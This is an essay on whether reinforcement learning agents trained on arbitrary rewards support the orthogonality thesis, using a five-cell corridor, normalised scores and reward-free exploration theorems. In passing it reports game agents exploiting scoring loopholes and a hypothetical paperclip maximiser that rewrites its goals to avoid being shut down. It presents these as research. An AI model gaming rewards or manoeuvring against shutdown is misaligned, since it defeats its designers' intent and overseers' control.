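# Reinforcement learning agents trained on arbitrary rewards as evidence that competence does not depend on goals

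## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The people who build the agent also write the reward function, the rule that sets the reward. They can base it on almost anything, such as points in a game, metres walked, or a quantity with no evident purpose. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, has produced skilled agents under many reward functions, including some that researchers drew at random or reversed.

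Some philosophers take this record as evidence for a broader claim, the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that a system of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could still be extremely intelligent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that good goals will not appear by themselves as systems get smarter, so designers have to build them in.

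*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) opposes the thesis. It argues that intelligence and values can't be cleanly separated, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to pick out what matters for an organism's survival. On that view, what a creature learns already depends on what it needs. Reinforcement learning seems to offer a way to test these competing views, because an experimenter can change the reward and keep everything else the same.

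### The argument in four steps

The argument from reinforcement learning to the thesis runs as follows.

1. The same learning method reaches similar skill under very different reward functions.
2. The reward function fixes the agent's goal.
3. So an agent's skill does not depend on its goal.
4. So the orthogonality thesis holds for trained systems.

Dung makes a similar argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, treating the reward function as a proxy for final goals and skill at maximising reward as a proxy for intelligence. Dung observes that engineers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function. For example, some game-playing agents find a loophole and very competently circle forever, collecting points instead of playing the game as its makers intended. An opponent, Dung says, would have to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires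 certain final goals.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that depends on whether all rewards are equally learnable. Dung grants one exception, which is that an agent learns almost nothing from a reward it receives too rarely. If the premise held without exceptions, agents would have goal-agnostic competence, meaning that training could make them equally skilled whichever goal it gave them.

Premise 2 raises the question of whether a trained system wants what it was rewarded for. The long-standing reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) attributes to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is a claim about what a reward function can express. According to it, anything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Even if the hypothesis is true and a designer expresses a goal perfectly, the trained agent might pursue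 something else. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought without becoming its aim. Dung's version is suitably conditional. It supposes that trained systems have goals in a thin sense, where ascribing a goal to a system describes a pattern in its behaviour.

Step 3 adds an induction. Researchers have tried some reward functions and not others, and the conclusion covers goals in general.

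The meaning of the thesis matters at step 4 because Bostrom asserts only that the combinations are logically possible, not that training can produce them. The generality of an agent's competence matters there too. Everitt and colleagues adopt a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, they ranked the game-playing and car-driving systems of 2018 below humans, however well each did in its own domain. Dung leaves open whether training on a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad real-world ability of a superintelligence.

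### How the learning works

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes a loop between agent and environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. In the basic theory, the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

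The agent's task is to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards it collects. If the loop has no natural end, that sum could be infinite, so researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, a reward on the second counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward on the third for 0.81. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does, either deterministically or by giving each action a probability.

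Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* points out that the reinforcement learning framework permits a formal distinction between capabilities and goals. Capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of how the environment behaves, and goals to the reward function. The notation therefore separates the two before anyone trains an agent, but experiments are needed to show whether they remain separate in what the agent learns.

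A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, illustrates these terms. The agent starts in cell 3. At each step it moves left, stays put or moves right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Every step that ends in cell 5 earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount is 0.9.

The best policy is to always move right. The first step ends in cell 4 and earns nothing. The second ends in cell 5 and earns 1. After that, the agent keeps pushing against the wall and earns 1 per step. Its return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

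An agent that picks among the three actions at random does much worse. The value of a cell is the expected return from starting there. Under the random policy, it equals the average, over the three actions, of the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the cell where the action leads. This relation is called the Bellman equation. Solving the five equations, one for each cell in the corridor, gives values of about 0.78, 1.04, 1.64, 2.79 and 3.76 for cells 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 3, so its expected return is about 1.64.

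Many learning methods use the action value, or Q-value, which is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following some policy. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and will act as well as possible after its next action. Moving right has a Q-value of 9, staying has 8.1 because it wastes a step, and moving left has 7.29 because it wastes two. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy doesn't need to plan, because it can just pick the action with the highest Q-value.

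If the reward moves to cell 1, the agent that always moves right collects nothing, which is less than random behaviour would collect, and its old Q-values favour the wrong actions. This agent is model-free: it learned its policy or Q-values directly from experience, without building an explicit picture of its surroundings, so it has to learn again. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what follows from each action. For the corridor, this is a table of fifteen entries, one for each action in each cell. Every entry stays true when the reward moves, so the agent only has to plan again. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) draws the same contrast for large problems: model-free methods produce agents specialised for one reward, while model-based methods learn something independent of the task but require heavy planning each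 time the reward changes.

So premise 1 can describe two rather different findings. In one, a method trained twice yields two specialists of equal skill. In the other, a single body of knowledge serves either goal. The latter is closer to what Bostrom's picture suggests, an intelligence that could be at the service of anything, and it is also the more demanding thing to demonstrate. (Some agents with no explicit world model may still have one that an observer could recover from their behaviour or value estimates, so the line is less sharp than the corridor makes it look.)

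### Measuring skill under different rewards

Premise 1 speaks of similar skill, which calls for a common scale. Raw returns do not provide one. Suppose a trained agent returns 7 in the corridor with the reward in cell 5, a little less than it would earn by idling for two steps and then heading right. To judge that figure we need to know what random behaviour and the best behaviour would earn. The normalised score puts the three together:

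normalised score = (agent's return − random return) / (best return − random return)

Here the score is (7 − 1.64) / (9 − 1.64), or about 0.73. Random behaviour scores 0 and the best known behaviour scores 1. A policy can score below 0. For example, the agent that always moves right scores about −0.22 once the reward is in cell 1.

By symmetry, rewarding cell 1 gives the same figures as rewarding cell 5, with left and right exchanged. A learning method that returned 7 in both cases would show the pattern of premise 1 on a small scale. Other reward functions do not match as neatly, even in the same corridor.

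| Reward function | Random return | Best return | Normalised score for a return of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step ending in cell 5 | 1.64 | 9 | 0.73 |
| 1 for each step ending in cell 1 | 1.64 | 9 | 0.73 |
| 1 for each step ending in cell 3 | 2.35 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 for each step ending in cell 5 | 163.93 | 900 | −0.21 |

The same return of 7 is respectable in the first row and worse than random in the last, although those two rows set the agent the same task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes the general fact behind this: multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policy is best, so the size of the numbers is arbitrary. Normalising removes both effects. Add 1 to the reward on every step in the corridor, and the returns of 9, 1.64 and 7 become 19, 11.64 and 17, while the score stays at 0.73.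 (The rule about constants holds for tasks that go on forever. In a maze that ends at the exit, a bonus for every step could make it pay to stay inside.)

Real benchmarks show the same spread. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Atari reference scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a professional human player in Pong, and 258.5 and 22,736.3 respectively in Kung-Fu Master. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, the success threshold is 12,000 on one reaching task and 700 on a walking task, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) normalises for that reason. An average of raw returns would mostly reflect the few tasks with large returns.

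Normalising still leaves the top of the scale uncertain. The best possible return can be calculated by hand in the corridor but is unknown in most environments of interest, so researchers use a stand-in. For Atari the convention is a human player's score, but *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that the median human world record on the same games was about 4,400% of that baseline, so a score of 1 is far below the best possible score. For simulated bodies, *ANO* (2026) uses another learning algorithm, TD3, as its expert. Touati and colleagues also report their results as a percentage of TD3's, and *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "optimal" scores taken from earlier work.

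This matters for premise 1. If the ceiling is whatever score another algorithm reached, then a reward function on which every algorithm does badly gets a low ceiling, and a score near 1 is easy to reach. The premise could then look true because failures don't show up in the scores. Random reward functions are the most exposed to this problem, since no human expert has practised them and earlier work has recorded no scores for them.

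The score also fails to account for difficulty. Suppose the agent now loses 1 for each step that ends in cell 5. The best return is then 0, and an agent that never moves achieves it, for a perfect score. The same agent scores −0.22 under the original reward, so perfect scores under the two rewards do not represent equal amounts of learning. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* to comparisons that treat a rise from 0.8 to 0.89 as being as hard as one from 0.9 to 0.99. There is no reason to expect the two to be equally hard in a game such as Super Mario, where finishing a level makes the score jump. They propose replacing each score with its percentile among the results of a set of reference algorithms, so that the scale reflects how hard each improvement is for those algorithms.

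Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Policy Information Capacity* that there is no generally accepted measure of difficulty, and they propose two. They run many untrained policies with random settings and measure how much a policy's settings reveal about the return it will get. If the settings make a large and consistent difference, the task should be easy to learn. The measure based on near-optimal performance, rather than on return in general, matched actual learning results better than the alternatives they tried. But they judged success by the normalised scores of existing algorithms, so even this measure describes difficulty for current methods.

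Premise 1 also depends on what counts as "the same learning method". Learning algorithms have settings, such as how large a step to take at each update, and researchers commonly tune these for each task before reporting results. Jordan and colleagues imagine an extreme case, an algorithm that treats every parameter of the policy as a setting. After enough tuning, it would look optimal without having learned anything itself. Milder tuning has a smaller effect of the same kind, because it also supplies information about the particular problem. Experiments that use the same settings for all their rewards are therefore much better evidence for premise 1 than experiments that tune for each reward separately.

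## What the orthogonality thesis says about possible systems and about trained ones

A high normalised score on an odd reward function is a fact about one trained agent. Whether it supports the orthogonality thesis depends on which version of the thesis is meant, because people have used the name for claims of very different strength, from claims about which minds could exist at all to claims about what engineers can build and how. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that the name was a poor choice because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", a much stronger claim than the theoretical possibility that the published arguments aim to establish. Two things can be correlated even when every combination of them is possible. Height and weight tend to go together, for example, although some tall people weigh little and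 some short people weigh a lot.

### Which minds could exist

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. A few combinations may be impossible. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also doesn't expect every combination to be equally easy to build. An AI that counts grains of sand should be simpler to create than one with human-like values. So finding that some rewards are harder to train agents on than others would not contradict Bostrom's paper.

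Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* is the fullest defence of the thesis as a claim about which systems are possible. Armstrong first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what they are. Armstrong then claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, but expressly avoids arguing that intelligence and goals vary freely as a system develops.

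Armstrong's defence starts from AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but that no computer could run. He therefore imagines a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G. The super-agent tries to design an AI that could run in our world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If it succeeds, an efficient real-world agent with goal G can exist.

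Someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis could reply that even the best available design for a system with goal G would be a poor one. Armstrong answers that if no efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G, then a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design one. Nor could any pattern of reinforcement learning train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong.

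Reinforcement learning experiments can provide evidence for the orthogonality thesis. If someone trains an agent to pursue a goal G with a certain level of skill, then that combination is possible, which refutes anyone who doubted it. But if every attempt to train an agent towards G fails, an efficient agent with that goal might still be possible, even if no known training method can produce it.

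Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same distinction more sharply. Yudkowsky presents the thesis as a claim about the space of possible designs, in which at least one agent pursues any given goal, unless the goal is itself intractable, like making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The claim does not extend to every architecture or every way of constructing agents. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, whose goals can only be functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework that design to pursue the goal of creating massive diamonds in the outside world. By this standard, the thesis could still be true even if reinforcement learning could not produce whole classes of goals.

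Some defences of the thesis risk making it true by definition. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, responds to Müller and Cannon's argument that a superintelligence would by definition be very good at ethical reasoning, so it would reflect on a goal like making paperclips and drop it. Häggström replies that a paperclip maximiser would judge any proposed change of goal by its current goal, and would usually find that switching leads to fewer paperclips. If it did switch because it had found a worthier goal, then maximising paperclips was never its final goal. This last step makes the thesis hard to test, since any system that abandons a goal on reflection counts as never having had it as a final goal. Yudkowsky's position in the Arbital article is more open to refutation, because it would count against the thesis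 if agents had special difficulty holding on to any goal other than being nice.

Evidence from game-playing agents does little to settle this dispute. An agent that has learned to play Pong does not reflect on whether Pong is worth playing, so its success is no evidence about what a system capable of such reflection would do.

### Efficiency, surroundings and human builders

Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which is about efficiency, is one of several claims that fall between bare possibility and ordinary training. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special intellectual difficulty planning how to make many. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at the task as we would be if we were paid, without extra complexity or blind spots.

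The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts this in the comments on the Arbital article. He thinks the only robust argument for orthogonality concerns agents with unlimited computing power and has no bearing on efficiency. He suggests several ways a goal might make a system less efficient. For instance, useful algorithms might be built around optimising sense data, so that redirecting them towards the outside world would take up a constant fraction of the system's resources. Or a system's behaviour might need to reflect its goals at every scale above some minimum, in which case complex goals would take more resources to pursue than simple ones.

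Such a handicap could be real and still matter little. In Christiano's toy model, the productivity of two rival projects varies at random, typically by a factor of two, and a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of coming out ahead. But Christiano thinks people are too quick to assume that losses are this small, and warns that an approach described as 10% as effective as another may really be 0.0001% as effective.

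Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong and a weak version of the thesis. Under the strong version, more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment. Under the weak version, each pairing is possible in at least one environment. They accept the weak version and offer counterexamples to the strong one.

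In Miller and colleagues' main example, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would have little reason to believe it. So it rewrites its own goals to give their wishes real weight, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down. A less intelligent system might not have seen the advantage, so here intelligence affects which goal the system ends up with. Miller and colleagues think that fierce competition among many such systems could push them all towards nearly the same goals, but that the full orthogonality thesis applies where one agent is far more powerful than everyone else.

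Most experiments with arbitrary rewards do not test Miller and colleagues' strong version of the orthogonality thesis. The experimenter fixes the reward function, the agent can't rewrite it, and nobody in the environment inspects the agent's goals and treats it better or worse as a result. Success in such a setting shows that an agent can competently pursue a particular goal in one fairly undemanding environment.

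Armstrong also claims that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on the goals of the systems we could build, which is a weaker claim than the one about possible agents. It would be false if there were large categories of goals that no superintelligence we designed could have, which Armstrong calls Incompleteness, or if every superintelligence we designed would end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls Convergence. Armstrong considers Convergence very unlikely, partly because designers who saw it coming would try hard to prevent it, but finds it more plausible that some types of goals are unreachable.

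Trained agents can provide stronger evidence against Convergence than against Incompleteness. A handful of equally skilled agents with very different goals would count against Convergence, at least at that level of skill. Any number of such agents would still be compatible with Incompleteness, because the unreachable categories of goals might be ones that nobody has tried.

### Goals that take shape in training

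Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he agrees that someone could in principle design a system with almost any bizarre goal. But he rejects a common picture of AI development, in which engineers make systems steadily smarter while others work separately to figure out, before some deadline, what goals to give them. This picture assumes that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are separate processes, an assumption Garfinkel calls the process orthogonality thesis.

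A thermostat is the simplest counterexample in the interview. It contains a metal strip that expands as it warms and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. Installing the strip makes the device behave as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady, and also makes it able to do so. Garfinkel sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning. An agent starts out acting more or less at random, and it isn't useful to describe it as pursuing anything. As it receives feedback, it looks more like it has a goal and gets better at achieving that goal.

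In an online Q&A after the interview, a user called EdoArad asked Garfinkel whether DeepMind's work on Atari games was evidence against his view, since general reinforcement learning systems had succeeded in many different circumstances. Garfinkel replied that if process orthogonality were true, we could draw a fairly clean line between changes that affect an agent's capabilities and changes that affect its goals. In practice, he said, many changes affect both, and when people train a new agent, its goals and capabilities "take shape together". He did allow some separation, since faster hardware helps with all sorts of agents. Someone might also be able to insert a minus sign into the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, and get a system that seems to be trying to lose. It would probably be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but it might still be pretty capable.

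EdoArad answered that this confused means with ends. An agent's intermediate goals will obviously improve as it becomes more capable, but a reinforcement learning agent's only final goal is to maximise its score, and that goal does not change. Garfinkel did not think the distinction was sharp enough to settle the matter, and doubted that questions like "What's my cat's utility function?" have definitive answers.

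EdoArad and Garfinkel were partly talking about different things when they referred to the agent's goal. EdoArad took it to be the reward function, which stays fixed during training. Garfinkel took it to be whatever best summarises the agent's behaviour, which changes a great deal. Their disagreement therefore depends on premise 2 of the argument from reinforcement learning, that the reward function determines the goal.

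The Atari results are weaker evidence for process orthogonality than they look. A method that learns each game from scratch builds up the skill and the goal together, as Garfinkel describes. The games also differ in their rules and images as well as their scoring, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward. The results do support the claim that one general learning method can serve many different goals, but Garfinkel already concedes something close to this when discussing hardware and fundamental research.

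### Out of reach, or only hard to add later

The fact that goals and capabilities take shape together doesn't imply that some goals can't be combined with high capability. The five-cell corridor shows why. A model-free agent rewarded in cell 5 learns to move right. That habit is its only skill and also the only sign of what its goal might be, so no step of training improved one without the other. A second agent trained with the reward in cell 1 will learn to move left and become just as skilled, even though its skill and goal also develop together.

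Unlike a model-based agent, a model-free agent can't take on a new goal after training and keep its skill. Adding the minus sign to Deep Blue, so that it tries to lose, resembles moving the reward for a model-based agent. The program would still know the rules of chess and be able to look ahead, but it might be worse at losing than at winning, because the programmers presumably chose many of its other rules with winning in mind.

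Armstrong relies on a more ambitious version of the same design. Suppose we could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. We could then connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would query the Oracle about its options and choose the best one for G. The combination would be a superintelligent system with goal G. If this works, goals can be added after a system's capabilities are built, at least in some designs. Garfinkel argues that people don't usually develop AI this way, and both could be right.

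To conclude that some goals are out of reach, we would need another premise, such as that nobody can supply the right feedback for them. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel imagines training a simulated house-cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot might throw out dusty valuables, or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. It would be very hard to write code that specifies which objects a person would want to keep. Until developers find better ways to convey what people want, they won't get a good house-cleaner from a hand-written reward function.

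This limits which goals developers can instil with one particular method. But the limit comes from the difficulty of stating the goal, and the same training might well produce a system that is excellent at removing dust. Randomly generated rewards avoid this problem because the code that generates them defines them exactly. Success with random rewards is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to train a system to want what people want.

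A different premise would be that general skills can develop only in the service of certain values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues along these lines, and dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Its evidence about how living things became intelligent supports Garfinkel's view that intelligence and values develop together, but the history of one kind of intelligence can't by itself show that no other kind is possible. To establish a limit on what training can produce, the argument would have to identify goals that can't drive the learning of general skills.

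Garfinkel draws the more practical conclusion that developers are likely to notice bad goals early. They would see that something was wrong with the dust-removing robot well before it learned how to take over the world, and probably before it could operate a door knob. Garfinkel admits in the interview that this is less reassuring for a system that plans cities, where mistakes are harder to see. This is also a prediction about when people would stop training, so someone who wanted a dust-removing superintelligence could continue.

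### What the readings predict

The table shows what to expect from agents trained on arbitrary rewards under each reading. Premise 1 requires the training reading, in the fourth row, which none of the defences of possibility above establishes.

| Reading | Who sets it out | What it predicts about trained agents | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent could exist for almost any pairing of skill and goal | Bostrom; Armstrong; Arbital, weak form | Nothing about any particular training method | A good argument that no design could work |
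| Such an agent need not be less efficient | Arbital, strong form, which Christiano doubts | With a suitable design, skill depends only on how tractable the goal is | An extra cost that remains whatever the design |
| Almost any pairing can hold in any environment | Miller and colleagues, who reject it | Agents keep their goals even when others react to those goals | Capable agents that change their goals under pressure from others |
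| Real training methods reach almost any pairing at similar cost | Readers who take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated" | Similar scores on varied rewards, with the same settings and amount of training | Some kinds of reward that repeatedly fail or cost far more |
| Giving a system skills and giving it goals are separate processes | Garfinkel, who rejects it | A finished system stays skilled when only its goal changes | Skill that disappears when the goal changes |

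How much a result should change someone's confidence in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a reader starts 50% confident in each of four claims. An experimenter then draws one reward function at random and trains one agent from scratch, using fixed settings. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

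| Claim | Result | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This goal can go with this level of skill | Success | 0.10 | 0 | Infinite | 100% |
| This goal can go with this level of skill | Failure | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 47% |
| This goal can go with superintelligence | Success | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Training reaches almost all goals at similar cost | Success | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 60% |
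| Training reaches almost all goals at similar cost | Failure | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Skills and goals come from separate processes | Success | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 50% |

If premise 2 holds, a single success proves the first claim, because any agent that has been built is possible. Without premise 2, the success shows only that the agent can score well under that reward. A failure is only weak evidence against the claim, since one training method covers a small part of the space of possible designs. A success does little to support the claim about superintelligence, because most people who doubt that a superintelligence could have a pointless goal already accept that a simple game-playing agent could be trained on one.

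A failure changes confidence in the claim about training more than a success does. Ten successes would raise confidence from 50% to about 98%, but eight successes and two failures would raise it to only about 62%, roughly what a single success would give. These figures assume that the ten results are independent. Ten rewards that all amount to reaching a visible object in the same maze would provide little more evidence than one. A reader should also discount failures that the claim allows for, such as those covered by Dung's exception for rewards that an agent almost never receives.

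The last row is neutral because training a new agent for each reward is compatible with either view of the process. To test process orthogonality, an experimenter has to change the goal of an already skilled system and see how much skill remains.

To make a convincing case for the orthogonality thesis as a claim about trained systems, experiments would have to vary the amount of training and the level of skill as well as the goal. One agent might need a hundred times as much practice to match another's score, and comparing only their final scores would hide that difference. If hard rewards need twice as much training as easy ones to reach modest skill but fifty times as much to reach high skill, experiments with modestly skilled agents would make goals look far more interchangeable than they are.

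## Theorems on separating skill from reward

Some designs separate skill from the goal. One example is a planner with three separate parts: a world model, a search procedure that uses the model to compare courses of action, and a reward function that ranks the results. In the five-cell corridor, the world model is the table of fifteen entries, and the reward function is a list of five numbers, one for each cell. The search can apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, assuming the best action is taken at every step. Changing the goal only requires replacing the five numbers and running the search again.

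This planner gets a normalised score of 1 on any list of five numbers that are not all equal, including lists drawn at random. (If they are all equal, random behaviour is already optimal and the score is undefined.) This follows from the planner's design, so no experiment is needed to show it, but the model must be correct and the search complete. A search from cell 1 that looked only two steps ahead would find a reward in cell 3 but miss one in cell 5. The planner's skill would then vary with the reward, even though the reward was still a separate, replaceable part.

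### Why learned agents mix the parts

Complete search soon requires too much computation. Even the corridor allows 59,049 sequences of ten moves, and a game with 20 options per move allows about ten trillion. Some methods avoid repeating work when there are few states, but they can't examine every possibility in a large environment. Model-free agents avoid this search by working out good actions during training and storing the result.

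This saving makes the agent less flexible, because the stored result applies to only one reward. The agent can save more by never learning what is irrelevant to its reward. The policy "always move right" contains no information about what moving left does, which the agent would need if the reward moved to cell 1. Full separation means keeping all such information in case some goal makes it useful, and giving up shortcuts that work for one task. Developers who want a system for a single task, or a few similar ones, have little reason to do that. On this argument, full separation is one end of a trade-off and not the default, and most trained systems probably lie in between.

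The argument matters for the training reading of the orthogonality thesis, which is about the resources needed, but it does not threaten the possibility reading. If making a system ready for any goal doubled the resources needed, developers might often choose to do it. If it multiplied them by a million, they would build specialists and retrain them for each new goal. The argument provides no figure, but theorists have calculated one for one of these resources, the amount of experience an agent needs.

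### The data needed to be ready for every reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split learning into two phases. The agent first explores without receiving any reward. After exploration ends, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to expose gaps in what it has seen. It must then use its records to compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. The environment has S states and A actions, each episode (one attempt) lasts H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

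Their algorithm uses experience to build a planner with separate parts. For each state and time step, it creates a temporary reward for being in that state at that time, and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs randomly chosen policies from this set, counts how often each action led to each next state, and turns the counts into a world model. Once the real reward is given, a standard planning method can use the model to find a policy for it.

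An agent can prepare for every reward function at once with about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². For a single reward function known in advance, about H²SA/ε² is enough. Preparing for every reward function therefore takes at least S times as many episodes, or at least 100 times as many in an environment with 100 states.

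The factor of S comes from having to estimate the whole probability distribution over next states. An agent that must be ready for any reward needs the full distribution, because an error in any part of it will matter under some reward function. With one known reward, the agent can judge an action by estimating a single average, the expected value of the next state.

Preparing for a long list of rewards takes far less experience than preparing for every possible reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that must prepare for a list of reward functions fixed independently of what it sees while exploring. The list's length can be any polynomial in S, A and H, and apart from logarithmic factors, preparing for the whole list takes no more experience than learning one known reward. Preparing for every reward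 takes more because the experience needed for m rewards grows roughly with log m, and covering every reward to a fixed accuracy would take a list whose length grows exponentially with S.

In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove that the best known methods for covering every reward can't be improved much. The figures below contain H³ where Jin and colleagues' lower bound has H², because they apply to a setting where the effects of an action may change from one time step to the next.

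| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Episodes needed, without constants and logarithms | Relative cost with 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | H³SA/ε² | 1 |
| A list of polynomial length, fixed in advance | H³SA/ε² | 1 |
| Every reward function | H³S²A/ε² | 100 |

The middle row holds only for small ε, because the full formulas contain a second term that matters when ε is larger. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the main term dominates Li and colleagues' bound only when ε is below about one in 500 billion. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises this threshold to about one in 2,000.

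These results support a version of premise 1, that a learning method can reach similar skill under very different rewards. If someone draws a thousand reward functions at random before exploration begins, an agent can prepare for all of them with about as much data as the theory requires for one. An agent that explored afresh for each reward would need more data. After learning more than S rewards separately, it would have used more than it takes to prepare for every reward at once.

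The guarantee is weak for rewards that are hard to find, though. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the agent can reach a certain state with a probability of at most one in a million. Suppose a reward function gives reward only in that state and episodes last 100 steps. The best possible return is then at most 0.0001, so an agent that never tries to reach the state is still within 0.01 of the best. It meets the guarantee even though its normalised score could be 0. The theorems cover such rewards only because they measure an agent's shortfall in absolute terms.

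They also treat every state as separate, so nothing learned about one state carries over to another. A video game has far more possible screens than any agent could visit, so a factor of S would be unworkable there. Real agents have to generalise across similar situations, and Jin and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Separating evaluation from reward

Successor features separate skill from reward with less computation, because the agent keeps a summary of what follows from its own behaviour instead of a full world model. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) traces the idea to work by Dayan in 1993. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed it into a method for environments where only the reward changes, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*.

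Suppose that a list of numbers φ, the features, describes each step, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. The weights w say how much each feature is worth. For a fixed policy and a discount factor γ, the Q-value is then

Q = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w

= ψ·w

Here E is the expected value when the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows the policy. The weights come outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, ψ, is the list of successor features, which depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward.

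In the corridor, let the features record which cell a step ends in, so that w lists the reward for each cell. An agent in cell 3 that always moves right ends its first step in cell 4 and every later step in cell 5. With a discount of 0.9, its successor features are (0, 0, 0, 1, 9). The dot product of these with any w is the value of always moving right from cell 3 under that reward.

| Rewards for cells 1 to 5 | Value of always moving right | Best possible value |
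|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 | 3.4 | 7 |

The figures in the middle column are all exact, but only the first row describes a good policy. The agent can immediately calculate how badly its old behaviour would do under a new reward, but the best behaviour would have different successor features, which the agent hasn't learned.

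The agent can improve somewhat by choosing the move that would be best if it followed the old policy afterward. The resulting policy is never worse than the old one, as *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) explains. When the reward is in cell 4, the agent walks there and stays, which is optimal. The method fails when the reward is in cell 1, because moving left once from cell 3 and then always moving right never reaches cell 1. All three actions therefore have a value of 0, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

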